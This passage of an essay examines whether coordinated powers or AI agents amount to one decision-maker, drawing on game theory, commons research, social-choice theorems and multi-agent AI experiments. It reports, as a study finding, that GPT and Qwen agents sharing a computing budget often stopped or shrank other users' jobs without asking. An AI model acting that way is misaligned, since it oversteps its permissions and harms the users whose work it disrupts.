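Universal restraint is only one of these outcomes. Suppose one privileged power takes every year and the other nine put up with it. The privileged power gets 2 a year and the others get −1. If one of the nine also took, it would get 1 that year, but under the grim trigger it would get −7 in every later year. It therefore gains nothing by taking if the discount factor δ is at least 1/4. If δ is 0.5, as many as five powers could take every year while the rest refrained. Any five or fewer of the ten could be the takers, so there are 638 such arrangements, including universal restraint. Everyone taking every year is also an equilibrium.

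The folk theorem identifies the patterns that would last if everybody expected them, but it does not explain how the powers come to expect the same one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare say that analysts sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. This is a large assumption when there are hundreds of stable arrangements. The ten powers might have met and chosen restraint, or they might have drifted into it because their early fleets were too small to take more and everyone got used to the quota. If they drifted, nobody chose the pattern, and the group may have no way to choose a different one.

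A group that can make joint decisions may find the grim trigger harder to use. After a breach, all ten powers would gain by forgiving the offender and returning to restraint. If they can easily meet and agree to forgive, a power that foresees this has less reason to fear punishment. A more unified group would therefore need a way to commit to punishing, or a milder penalty that it was willing to carry out.

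### Three fisheries with the same catch

Imagine three versions of the fishery in which nobody takes extra fish.

In one version, a single owner commands all the boats. It would bear the whole damage of 10 for a gain of 3, so it leaves the extra fish in the sea. In another, the ten powers sign a treaty and create an inspectorate, which detects half of all breaches and fines each offender 5. The expected fine of 2.5 is more than the 2 that a breach would bring. In the last version, only mutual deterrence restrains the powers. Each leaves the extra fish because it expects the others to start taking them if it does.

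Apart from the cost of the inspectorate, the outcome is the same in all three fisheries. An economist could describe each one as maximising a weighted sum of the ten powers' payoffs and could not tell from the catch records which was which, but differences appear when circumstances change.

| Change | Single owner | Treaty with an enforcer | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new commons, such as satellite orbits | Makes a rule for orbits | The enforcer can act only if its mandate covers orbits or the parties extend it | Restraint and a scramble are both possible |
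| A changed payoff: the sea can now spare four extra units a year without damage | Takes four units and decides who gets them | The enforcer fines anyone who takes, until the parties change the quota | The four units go to waste, or too many powers try to take them |
| A new entrant with a discount factor of 0.1 | Licenses it or shuts it out | The enforcer can bind it if it joins, or if the treaty allows action against outsiders | The entrant takes every year, and the others must tolerate this or start taking too |

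The new entrant is a serious problem for mutual deterrence. If all eleven powers take, each ends up at −8. But the entrant cares so little about later years that the threatened loss amounts to only about 0.9 in present terms, less than its immediate gain of 2. If the other ten carry out their threat, each of them falls from −1 to −8. They would do better to make an exception, but nobody has the authority to declare one, and a power that sees the entrant go unpunished may conclude that it can take as well.

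These cases show the difference between coordinated behaviour and joint decision. Behaviour is coordinated when each party's actions fit the others'. A joint decision also requires a procedure that can respond to a new situation with one answer that all the parties follow. The single owner has such a procedure, but the powers that only deter one another do not. The treaty powers have one if they can amend the treaty by a vote that binds everybody. If every change needs the consent of all ten, the treaty is mainly a record of a decision they once made together, like the plan of Pettit's rescuers on the beach.

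*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with a problem much like that of the four extra units. In one trial, nine AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running Anthropic's model Haiku had to choose between two sites for their jobs. They had all been avoiding site A. When the experimenters shared the news that a job had succeeded there, all nine chose A, which was a sensible response for each agent but not for the group. The group could have completed eight jobs, but only if some agents had gone to the other site. The agents had identical instructions and could not see one another's choices, so they had no way to coordinate who went where. If they had known how much room each site had, they could have completed 7.29 jobs on average by each choosing A with a probability of 0.81.

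It therefore matters whether a group has avoided a few tragedies of the commons or would avoid every possible one. Ten powers could protect one fishery for a century by habit. If they also dealt promptly with orbits, engineered viruses and an unexpected newcomer, we could reasonably infer that they had some way of deciding together, even if outsiders couldn't identify it. This would still be an inference from behaviour, which would be unnecessary only if we defined a singleton by its outcomes.

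### Hardin's coercion and Ostrom's commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the tragedy of the commons famous in a 1968 essay. He described herders who each add animals to an open pasture until they destroy it. He thought appeals to conscience would not save the pasture, because they would restrain only the herders who had a conscience. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected, as when citizens vote for taxes that they would not pay voluntarily. The treaty with an enforcer fits this description, because the parties agree to it jointly and coercion makes the agreement last.

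The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the users of a commons often protect it themselves, though many of Hardin's readers had concluded that only governments could. Her research group compared studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from many countries. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and the other 11 had no organisation. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems.

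Ostrom did not find a single group that used the grim trigger. She looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common and gave up, because the rules varied so much from place to place. She found instead some broader regularities, which she called design principles:

- Everybody knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and each user's share of the costs matches their share of the benefits.
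- Most of the people living under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors watch the users and the state of the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and rise for repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource belongs to a larger system, smaller organisations work inside larger ones.

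A later review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the principles. In those studies, lasting systems had most of the principles and failed systems did not.

One of Ostrom's earliest cases was a groundwater basin on the coast near Los Angeles. Cities, water companies and oil companies were pumping out water faster than nature replaced it, and seawater was seeping in. Each pumper gained by continuing as long as the others did. They began to meet every month in a private water association, where they argued about who was to blame and what to do. They went to court, and limits on pumping became legally binding. They then persuaded the legislature and local voters to create a district that could charge pumpers and pay to refill the basin. The pumpers remained separate organisations with separate interests, but they now had a body that could make decisions about the basin for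 all of them.

This history suggests that real groups rarely protect a changing resource by deterrence alone. Several of the design principles are ways of making joint decisions, and the rest mostly help people keep to them. Laboratory experiments suggest the same. In one design, each of eight people divided tokens between a private investment and a common pool. The group earned most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the pool, while the equilibrium for self-interested players was 64. Anonymous participants who could not communicate put in even more than 64. When participants could talk, they put in less, although nothing bound them to keep their word.

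Ostrom's findings are harder to extend to the whole world. The water users relied on a court and a legislature above them, and ten sovereign powers have neither. Her groups also usually governed one resource each. The powers could have a good fisheries commission, climate agency and authority for satellite orbits, and each might be a group agent in its own field. But suppose the climate agency wanted to shade the Earth with mirrors in orbits that the orbital authority wanted to keep clear. Unless some further procedure could settle the dispute, the world would have several successful decision-makers at the top and would still be multipolar.

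### A moral code as an equilibrium

Ohio State University's notes suggest that one can interpret the pattern players follow in a repeated game as a "social norm" supported by the threat of punishment. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is a norm of this kind, and the folk theorem makes it plausible that such a code could last without a government.

The theorem also implies that bad codes can be self-enforcing. If a code required nine powers to put up with the privileged one and punish anybody who objected, each of the nine might obey for the same reasons it would obey a fair code. So self-enforcement alone doesn't show that the followers wanted the result.

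The fishery also shows how much Bostrom demands when he requires the code to coordinate world society. "Never take an extra unit" is a clear rule, but it wastes fish once the sea can spare four units. A better code could include conventions for sharing, such as letting the powers take turns in alphabetical order. This would solve the problem without any central body, as long as everybody agreed that the sea could spare four units. If half the powers thought it could spare only two, followers of the same code would accuse one another of cheating.

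Nobody could write a code that covered every such case in advance, but a code could tell its followers how to settle new cases, for example by accepting a council's ruling or the result of a vote. It would then be an unwritten constitution, and its followers would have a decision mechanism. Such a code has a good claim to make the world a singleton, but it does so by adding the mechanism that seemed to distinguish a republic from a moral code.

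### Waste without hostility

In his 2005 note, Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson as showing that, without a singleton, a race to colonise space would burn up humanity's "cosmic commons". Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who spread from star to star. A ship lands at an empty star, a colony grows there, and the colony launches more ships. Whoever arrives first gets the star. The number of ships from one colony that can be expected to survive the journey is

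G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend on ships, C is the cost of each ship, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. A colony that waits longer has more to spend, and a faster or sturdier ship costs more.

Suppose each colony at the frontier founded two more on average, so that G was 2. Some colony could then launch fewer ships a little earlier and still expect at least one to survive. Its descendants would get ahead of everyone else's. This would repeat until G fell to 1. The colonies would still grow enormously, but they would use that growth to build ships that are mostly destroyed on the way. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into charcoal and ash.

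This can happen even if no colonist is hostile or wants it. Those who prefer to stay and build a lasting civilisation fall behind the frontier, so it fills with people who value speed. Each power in the fishery had reason to regret the damage, but Hanson's colonists may feel no regret, because selection has changed who is making the decisions.

The model supports Bostrom's claim only in part. Hanson assumes that colonies have varied values and enough autonomy to act on them, and that nobody enforces property rights in unreached stars. He does not show that only a singleton could enforce such rights, and he leaves property rights and other kinds of coordination among colonies to later work. He does think the rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly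 humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, raises a different doubt. If each ship travels a very long way before it stops, colonisation takes only a few generations, so selection has less time to work.

People can also waste resources without racing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose each person values the simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good. If they choose separately, everyone picks simulations, which harms nobody and gives each person a value of 1. If they all chose the shared good, each would get a million galaxies of it at a thousandth of the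 value, for a total of 1,000.

Forethought, a research group, calls the shared good a moral public good, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The group compares three ways of controlling $100 trillion in a world of ten billion people. Everyone there wants some basic comforts, cares a good deal about their simulations, and cares very slightly about the shared good.

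| Who decides | Basic comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost all | Nothing |
| Ten billion people decide separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people decide together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The dictator has no coordination problem but still buys none of the shared good, because nobody else contributes to it. In this example, many people deciding jointly reach a result that neither a single ruler nor an uncoordinated crowd would choose. A world dictatorship and a world republic may both be singletons, but they would not be interchangeable solutions to the same problem.

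The obvious alternative to a government is a contract in which everyone promises to contribute if enough others do. Forethought doubts this would work. If the contract requires everyone to sign, one refusal is enough to block it. If it requires only 90%, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people for the shared goods they vote for.

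Repeated dealings might help, and Forethought says it has spent less time on mechanisms with several rounds. But it would be hard to see what someone did with a distant galaxy, and harder to punish them for it. The result also depends on people's preferences. Some people may give a fixed share of their wealth to good causes regardless of what the money achieves, as many seem to do now, and coordination would not lead them to give more.

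### One AI agent or several

AI agents that share a resource may get in one another's way because they reason alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents built on a GPT model chose between two roads. A one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made them crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but did not all settle on one road. The result counts against the idea that a population becomes one agent when its members think alike.

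*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a single one more directly. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for releasing software, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. In some runs, one agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another. The scores below, for two Claude models, show the percentage of the best possible value achieved in the first two settings and the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully in the clinic.

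| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

With the food orders and bookings, one user in each group made a specific request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

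In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, though Opus 5 agents never did. But much of the loss came from inaction and late messages rather than interference. As the groups grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. With the orders and bookings, the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the special request, but often had not received it before paying.

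Besides being one decision-maker, the single agent had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly. The remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tried help separate the effects of these two advantages. In the computing setting, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Groups of four and eight then outperformed the single agent. With the orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages helped far more, and fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed.

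The agents in the clinic needed no leader. The experimenters told each of them to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information that came through other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's scores. Separate agents with suitable shared rules can therefore do better than one agent in charge of everything. But the experimenters wrote these rules after studying the agents' mistakes, and the agents had no procedure of their own for changing them if the clinic's problems changed.

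## Does an efficient agreement give the parties a single goal?

The catch records of all three fisheries fitted one weighted sum of the ten powers' payoffs. More generally, if no alternative would make every party to an agreement better off, and the parties are willing to settle some questions by lottery, the agreement is a best choice for some weighted sum of their utilities, so an outsider could describe them as one agent with that sum as its goal. This is the strongest formal argument that separate powers could become a single decision-maker without a government, but it is much weaker when the parties disagree about the facts.

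### Reading the weights off a frontier

Suppose two powers, A and B, must decide who will run a newly opened stretch of seabed.

| Plan | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|
| A runs it | 10 | 0 |
| They run it jointly | 7 | 7 |
| B runs it | 0 | 10 |

The powers can also choose between plans by lottery. If they toss a coin between A's plan and the joint plan, A's expected utility is 8.5 and B's is 3.5. On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, every lottery between two plans falls on the straight line between them. The achievable outcomes then form a convex set, meaning the line between any two of them stays inside the set. The Pareto efficient outcomes lie along its outer edge, called the frontier.

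If A's utility has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w, the joint plan scores 7 for any w, A's plan scores 10w, and B's plan scores 10(1 − w). The joint plan has the highest score when w is between 0.3 and 0.7. At exactly 0.7, it ties with A's plan and with every lottery between the two, including the one that gives A 8.5 and B 3.5. Every point on the frontier is a best choice for some choice of weights.

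The general proof is geometric. No achievable outcome is better for both parties than an efficient one, so the set of outcomes better for both does not overlap the achievable set. Both sets are convex, so a straight line can separate them, and its slope gives the weights. With more than two parties, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

This argument requires that the powers be able to choose between plans by lottery. Suppose the joint plan were worth only 4 to each power. If the powers had to pick one plan outright, the joint plan would still be efficient, because each alternative is worse for one of them. But no w would make it maximise a weighted sum, since w would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. A coin toss between the other two plans would be worth 5 to each power, so the joint plan would no longer be efficient. Real powers might refuse to let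 a coin decide who controls a seabed, or refuse to honour the result.

The case for treating the parties as one agent is stronger when they bargain over several matters at once. Suppose A and B have made separate efficient agreements on fisheries and satellite orbits. In fisheries, B can give A one unit of utility by giving up one. In orbit, A can give B three units by giving up one. The fisheries agreement therefore gives the two powers' utilities equal weight, while the orbits agreement gives A's three times the weight of B's. If B gives up two units in fisheries and A gives up one in orbit, each ends up one unit better off. Package deals like this remain possible until the weights are the same in every field. Powers that bargained efficiently over everything would therefore act as if they had a single goal.

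An observer can calculate this goal once the deal exists, but it does not explain how the parties reached the deal. It may also be a goal that one of them would reject. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy is also efficient if it serves one party and gives the other a weight of zero.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Those weights describe one choice at a time. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a result about a group's entire ranking of lotteries, using three assumptions:

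- Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The odds in each lottery are known to everyone. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If the group also has every preference that all its members share, none of the weights needs to be negative. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi considers one fixed set of preferences, whereas Arrow looks for a procedure that works for every set.

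By the third assumption, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between the values of the two, and so is the group's. The only functions that preserve averages for every possible mixture of lotteries are weighted sums with a constant added.

Harsanyi's theorem shows what form a group's goal must take if the group is a coherent agent in the strict sense and respects its members' unanimous views. It cannot prove that groups are such agents, because his second assumption is that the group is one. The weights mean nothing until someone fixes a scale for each member's utility, since doubling A's utilities and halving A's weight changes no decision.

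Peter Diamond, another economist, objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. If the group maximises expected utility, it must also be indifferent between choosing a patient and tossing a coin, because the toss averages two equally good outcomes. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance.

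A common reply is that Diamond describes the outcomes too briefly. If an official picks the first patient, the outcome includes an unfairness to the second that a fair toss would have avoided. A group can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility over these fuller outcomes. This answers the objection, but the assumption then rules out much less, because almost any pattern of choices fits some utility function if the description of an outcome may include how it came about. The members must also care about fairness themselves, or it will not enter the weighted sum. Insisting on drawing lots for scarce medicine would hardly make a world council seem less of a single agent.

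### A bet that both parties want

Powers planning for the next century rarely know the probabilities of future events. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of a resource, and each power's utility equals the number of units it receives. They disagree about an event E, such as a major volcanic eruption within ten years. A gives it a probability of 90% and B gives it 10%. They could take 50 units each or make a bet in which A gets everything if E happens and B gets everything if it doesn't. Each expects 90 units from the bet, so both prefer it, even though their expectations add up to 180 units and there are only 100 to divide.

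A single agent with fixed weights would see the matter differently. Suppose it gives E a probability of p and weights the two powers w and 1 − w. It values the bet at

p × 100w + (1 − p) × 100(1 − w)

This is an average of the value of giving everything to A and the value of giving everything to B, so it can never exceed the larger of the two, and the bet is never the agent's strict favourite, whatever its beliefs and weights. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between the bet and every other division. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a p of 0.9, it values an equal split at 50, the bet at 58, and giving everything to A at 60.

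In that example, a single agent with equal weights could still choose the bet, since it would tie for best. Critch gives a case in which it could not. Alice and Bob are about to share a cake, and each values half of it at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot that divides it, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they bet the whole cake on the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. But a robot with fixed weights cuts the cake in half if each person's weight is between a third and two-thirds, so each gets only 20. With more unequal weights, one person gets nothing. Every fixed-weight policy is therefore worse than the bet for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate.

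### Is the agreement genuine?

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove that the problem is general in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They consider a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, adopts any belief that all its members share, and always reaches a Pareto efficient decision. The only way such a group can combine its members' beliefs is to copy one member's.

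Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, proved a related result in 1995. He required the group to follow the same axioms of rational choice as its members and to satisfy the Pareto principle, meaning it must share any preference they all have. If the members differ enough in their beliefs and values, the group must adopt one member's probabilities or utilities. Under a stronger version of the principle, no group preferences meet both requirements.

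Letting people hold vaguer beliefs helps only a little. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets each person consider many probabilities and find some more plausible than others. A planner who follows the Pareto principle must still ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If A's best guess is 50% and B's is 51%, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

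Mongin responded by questioning the Pareto principle itself. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some want to be rid of their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure it and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin calls this agreement for contradictory reasons spurious unanimity, and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

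Shared beliefs do not always prevent this. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think that the chance of one state of the world is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and would give Bob −70 in that state and 30 otherwise. The status quo is worth 0 to each. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the chance were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%. Yet their payoffs from the reform add up to −40 in either state, so anybody who weights them equally will reject it.

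The charge of spurious unanimity is persuasive against a planner who treats the parties' agreement as evidence that a policy is good, but less so when the parties are sovereign. No higher authority can tell A and B that their bet rests on a mistake, and each will sign because it expects to win. Given the results of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin, such powers can either set up a body with one consistent set of beliefs, which will refuse some deals that all of them want, or make every deal they all want and give up being a single agent of this kind.

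Pooling evidence before a decision would remove some disagreements and avoid mistakes that counting opinions can cause. Mongin describes two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who draws a white ball will think it is probably the only one and say odd. If both say odd, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and the group should believe it is even, although each member believes it is odd.

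In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks what a group would have to do to be a rational agent in the orthodox sense, with beliefs that respond properly to evidence. Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Both value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Both want to fight. A group that takes the ordinary average of their values and beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning, values the duel at −0.75, and prefers no duel.

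They then learn that the second man does not have the superior weapon they thought he might have. By the usual rule for updating beliefs, the group's probability that the first man will win should rise from 50% to 83%. But if the men update separately and the group averages their new beliefs, the result is 72%. This resembles a mismatch that Dietrich and List found in voting. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid this problem only by multiplying its members' beliefs (a geometric average) and adding their values. Such a group can be fully rational, but it is guaranteed to follow unanimous preferences only when its members also agree about all the probabilities. It may therefore refuse the duel, and the bet on E, against everyone's wishes.

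### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch instead lets the parties bet, and each party calculates its expected utility with its own beliefs. The set of achievable results is still convex, so an efficient policy still maximises a weighted sum of these expected utilities. With equal weights, the bet on E scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90, while an equal split scores 50.

The weights then have to change as events unfold. Critch proves that an efficient policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what has actually happened. If A and B start at 1:1 and E occurs, their new weights are

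1 × 0.9 : 1 × 0.1 = 9 : 1

If E does not occur, they are 1:9. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but the policy gives more priority to the interests of whoever predicted better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to settling a bet and think it matters for treaties and joint ventures as well as for machines.

Over time, even modest disagreements could leave one party with almost no influence. Suppose A and B forecast 100 separate events, and A considers each one 60% likely while B considers it 40% likely. If 60 of them occur and B never adjusts its forecasts, A ends up with about 3,300 times B's weight. An agreement that both parties had good reason to sign would have turned a world order that began as an equal partnership into something close to a dictatorship.

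One can still describe the result as a single agent, though an odd one. Critch shows that an efficient policy is exactly what would suit an imaginary agent who believes that either A's picture of the world is correct and only A's interests matter, or B's picture is correct and only B's interests matter. This agent would treat each new fact about volcanoes as evidence about whose interests count. Critch acknowledges that many people consider it a basic error to mix facts and values in this way. The parties share a single plan, but none of them has the beliefs and goals that would make sense of it.

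The result requires the parties to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B suspected that A had seen geological data, B ought to revise its own estimate before betting. Parties may also lie about their beliefs, or about how well they could do without a deal. Critch, who has in mind two nations that could share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build two, lists these as unsolved problems. The agreement is also hard to keep, because once E has occurred, B would much prefer to return to equal weights. The shift to 9:1 will last only if B has a reason to honour it or is forced to.

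### Committees with vetoes

Many alliances avoid weights and give each member a veto. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, considers such groups in *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his example, a two-member committee can change its pizza only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever of the two they already have. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank either pizza above the other but isn't indifferent between them, since an indifferent agent would swap them freely.

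Incomplete preferences do not make a group easy to exploit. The classic victim of exploitation has cyclic preferences, like the three-bloc parliament, and will pay a little for each change until it is back where it started, but poorer. A committee whose members have vetoes cannot be exploited this way, because it accepts a change only if no member loses by it. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles.

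Where such a group ends up depends on where it starts. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and each can veto any change. If they start from an equal split, both will accept the bet on E. If A already holds everything, A will veto even the bet, because it would expect only 90 units from it. Wentworth thinks financial markets work in the same way. Traders make only the exchanges that suit them, so a market's later choices depend on who became rich earlier. In economists' terms, the market has no "representative agent", a single imaginary person whose preferences would explain what the whole market does.

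Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a group would be. The argument that persuaded him grew out of a conversation that appears, in stylised form, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets it out with a second pizza example, in which two people receive random offers to swap their pizza for another:

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
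|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes an offer to switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes an offer to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though those two switches would have gotten them pepperoni.

A contract would solve this. John gives up his veto over the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If one offer comes up more often than the other, they can make the promises apply only with certain probabilities, chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. If this happens one time in ten, each gains 0.1 on average. The contract also completes the committee's preferences, since the committee now ranks pepperoni above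 anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group maximises a single utility function.

If this argument applies to an alliance of great powers, vetoes would be only a stage on the way to a common goal. The argument has gaps, several of which its authors point out. They assume that the members have the same beliefs about future offers. Bets and insurance might help members who disagree, but by Critch's result, efficient bets would keep shifting the weights on the members' goals. Bargaining can also break down, as it did in Bostrom's example of two people who each wanted sixty cents of a dollar. A broker could charge for arranging such contracts, so if they were cheap, somebody would presumably have arranged most of them already. Yet most economists still think that real markets have no representative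 agent, which suggests that the contracts are often too expensive to write or too hard to enforce.

A contract between members cannot create preferences that the members lack. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who are torn between several utility functions and prefer one lottery to another only if all those functions agree. They require that the group not consider X at least as good as Y if no member does. They prove that, for each combination of one function from every member, the group's own set of functions must then include a weighted sum of those functions. If all the members are undecided between the same two goals, the group has to stay undecided too, so no efficient agreement will give it a single goal.

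### Merging or remaining a coalition

In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, argued that advanced AI systems might coordinate far more easily than humans by merging their utility functions. Two systems could build a successor that maximised the combined function, then give it their resources. Neither could then break the agreement, because they would no longer exist as separate powers.

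Merging solves the enforcement problem but makes the terms permanent. The parties have to choose the weights before they know what will happen, and nobody remains to renegotiate them. They must also choose the successor's beliefs. If it has one set of beliefs and fixed weights, it will refuse bets that both makers would have wanted. If it follows Critch's rule, it may eventually neglect one of its makers almost entirely. States have a further difficulty, because a government can't show its neighbours the code that determines its decisions.

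The weighted sum also assumes a fixed list of parties. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, considers economies in which AI systems can copy, merge, split and rewrite themselves. The separating line that yields the weights may still exist, but it supports an agreement only while the parties and their preferences stay the same. Suppose each party has an equal weight and A splits into two copies. If both copies count as parties, A's side doubles its influence without persuading anyone.

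In 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a different way of combining goals, which he called "geometric rationality". In its simplest form, the group multiplies its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. An equal split of the 100 units scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, while giving everything to A scores 100 × 0 = 0. If all of A's utilities are multiplied by ten, the equal split is still the best non-random division, because every product grows by the same factor. If the group added utilities with equal weights, it would then give everything to A.

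The methods value the options in the 100-unit problem as follows. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Equal split | All to A | Bet on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One agent, weights 0.6 and 0.4, P(E) = 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Critch's rule, starting at 1:1 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Product of expected utilities | 2,500 | 0 | 8,100 |

Multiplying the patients' expected utilities also favours a coin toss, as Diamond wanted. If getting the medicine is worth 1 to each patient, a toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the dose to either patient outright scores 0. The group therefore strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible results, which no maximiser of expected utility can do. Garrabrant accepts this consequence. But once the toss has favoured the first patient, that result also scores 0, so the group prefers to toss again. To avoid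 tossing coins forever, its members have to bind themselves to the first result, and a formula for comparing outcomes gives them no way to do that.

Both addition and multiplication require the group to know what its members want. In the seabed example, the joint plan has a total utility of 14, so if A falsely claims that running the seabed alone is worth 15 to it, a group that adds up reported utilities will give A the seabed. In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made incentives for honesty central to what he called "coalitional agency". On his view, a large agent is better understood as a coalition whose parts keep their own goals and decide through procedures that give them reason to be honest. Such a coalition is closer to a republic than to Wei Dai's merger, because its members survive and can keep bargaining.

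The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. A coalition of powers that kept such information secret would likewise sometimes miss deals that would have benefited all of them. Its decisions would then lie inside the frontier, where no set of positive weights makes them a best choice.

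## What does harmony among the parts mean, and why is it disputed?

Harmony is the internal condition that the parts must meet for the whole to count as one agent. People disagree about which kind of unity this requires. The members of a coalition may miss some worthwhile deals but still keep the peace, answer a new danger with one plan, or be glad to belong. The word "harmony" has no standard definition in this debate. Bostrom's 2005 note doesn't use it, and allows the parts of a singleton to have "disparate goals" as long as the whole can solve global coordination problems.

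### Early attempts at a definition

Bostrom discussed singletons on a mailing list several years before he published a definition. In September 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took him to mean that a singleton would have a noncompetitive ecology. In *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) replied that a singleton faces no external competition but could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside. On this account, a singleton's parts need no harmony and may even destroy one another.

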